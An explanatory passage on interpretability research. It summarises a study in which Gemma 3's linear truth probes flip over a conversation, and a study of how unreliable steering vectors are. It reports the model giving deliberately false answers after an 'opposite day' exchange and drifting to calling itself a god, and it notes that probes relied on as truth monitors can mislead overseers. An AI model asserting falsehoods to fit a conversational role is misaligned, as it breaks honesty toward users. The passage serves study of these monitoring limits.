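If a feature has a direction, that direction should mean the same thing in every context. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, using Gemma 3, mainly the 27-billion-parameter version. They wrote yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and gave the model each question with both possible answers. A linear probe on the activation at the answer learned to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

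The probe worked well on new questions until the researchers added a short exchange in which the user declares it "opposite day" and the model gives false answers. The probe then scored the incorrect answers as more factual than the correct ones. A probe for ethical answers flipped in the same way. The original probe had apparently learned which answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the correct one. The team therefore trained a new probe on questions both with and without this exchange.

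They then replayed longer conversations, one in which a model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it makes claims about chakras and finally calls itself a god. The new probe still separated true from false answers to general questions. On questions about the topic of the conversation, it flipped. The model's own accuracy changed in a similar way:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
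|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 12% | 95% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 46% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | – | 0% |

A conversation the model produced itself had much the same effect as a replayed one. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings flipped back and forth with the side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories on similar themes changed the readings much less. The flips were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter model.

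The results fit better with a fixed direction that was mislabeled, as with the black and white discs in Othello, than with a truth direction that had moved. If the direction had moved, the probe should have failed on general facts too, and it did not. The direction may represent what the character the model is playing would assert, which still agrees with the facts on most general questions. On this reading, the results don't refute the hypothesis, but an SAE latent labeled "true statement" would mislead anyone who relied on it in a long conversation.

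A new probe, fitted to both general and topical questions within the conversation, would help to show whether the conversation had moved the model's linear representation of truth or removed it. If the probe worked well but pointed in a different direction from the old one, the representation would have moved. If no linear probe worked on both kinds of question, the conversation would have removed the representation for those questions.

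Lampinen and colleagues found that steering with the same vector could have opposite effects on a model's answers at different points in a conversation. This is evidence against the claim that a fixed vector always changes a concept in the same way. It is weaker evidence about how the model stores the concept, because later layers may use the same direction differently as the context changes. The researchers also steered at a different position in the text from the one where they fitted the probes, and they caution that they did not test whether the model uses the directions the probes found. They studied only a few conversations.

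Directions can also vary with the wording of a prompt. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared steering vectors from seven types of prompt on 36 datasets about the behaviour of Llama 2-7B-Chat. Different types of prompt produced vectors with clearly different directions for the same behaviour, but the vectors worked about equally well and tended to succeed on the same datasets. Other features that vary with the behaviour in each type of prompt may explain part of the difference. Within a dataset, steering was more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of activations pointed in similar directions. A single direction therefore seems to describe some behaviours much better than others.
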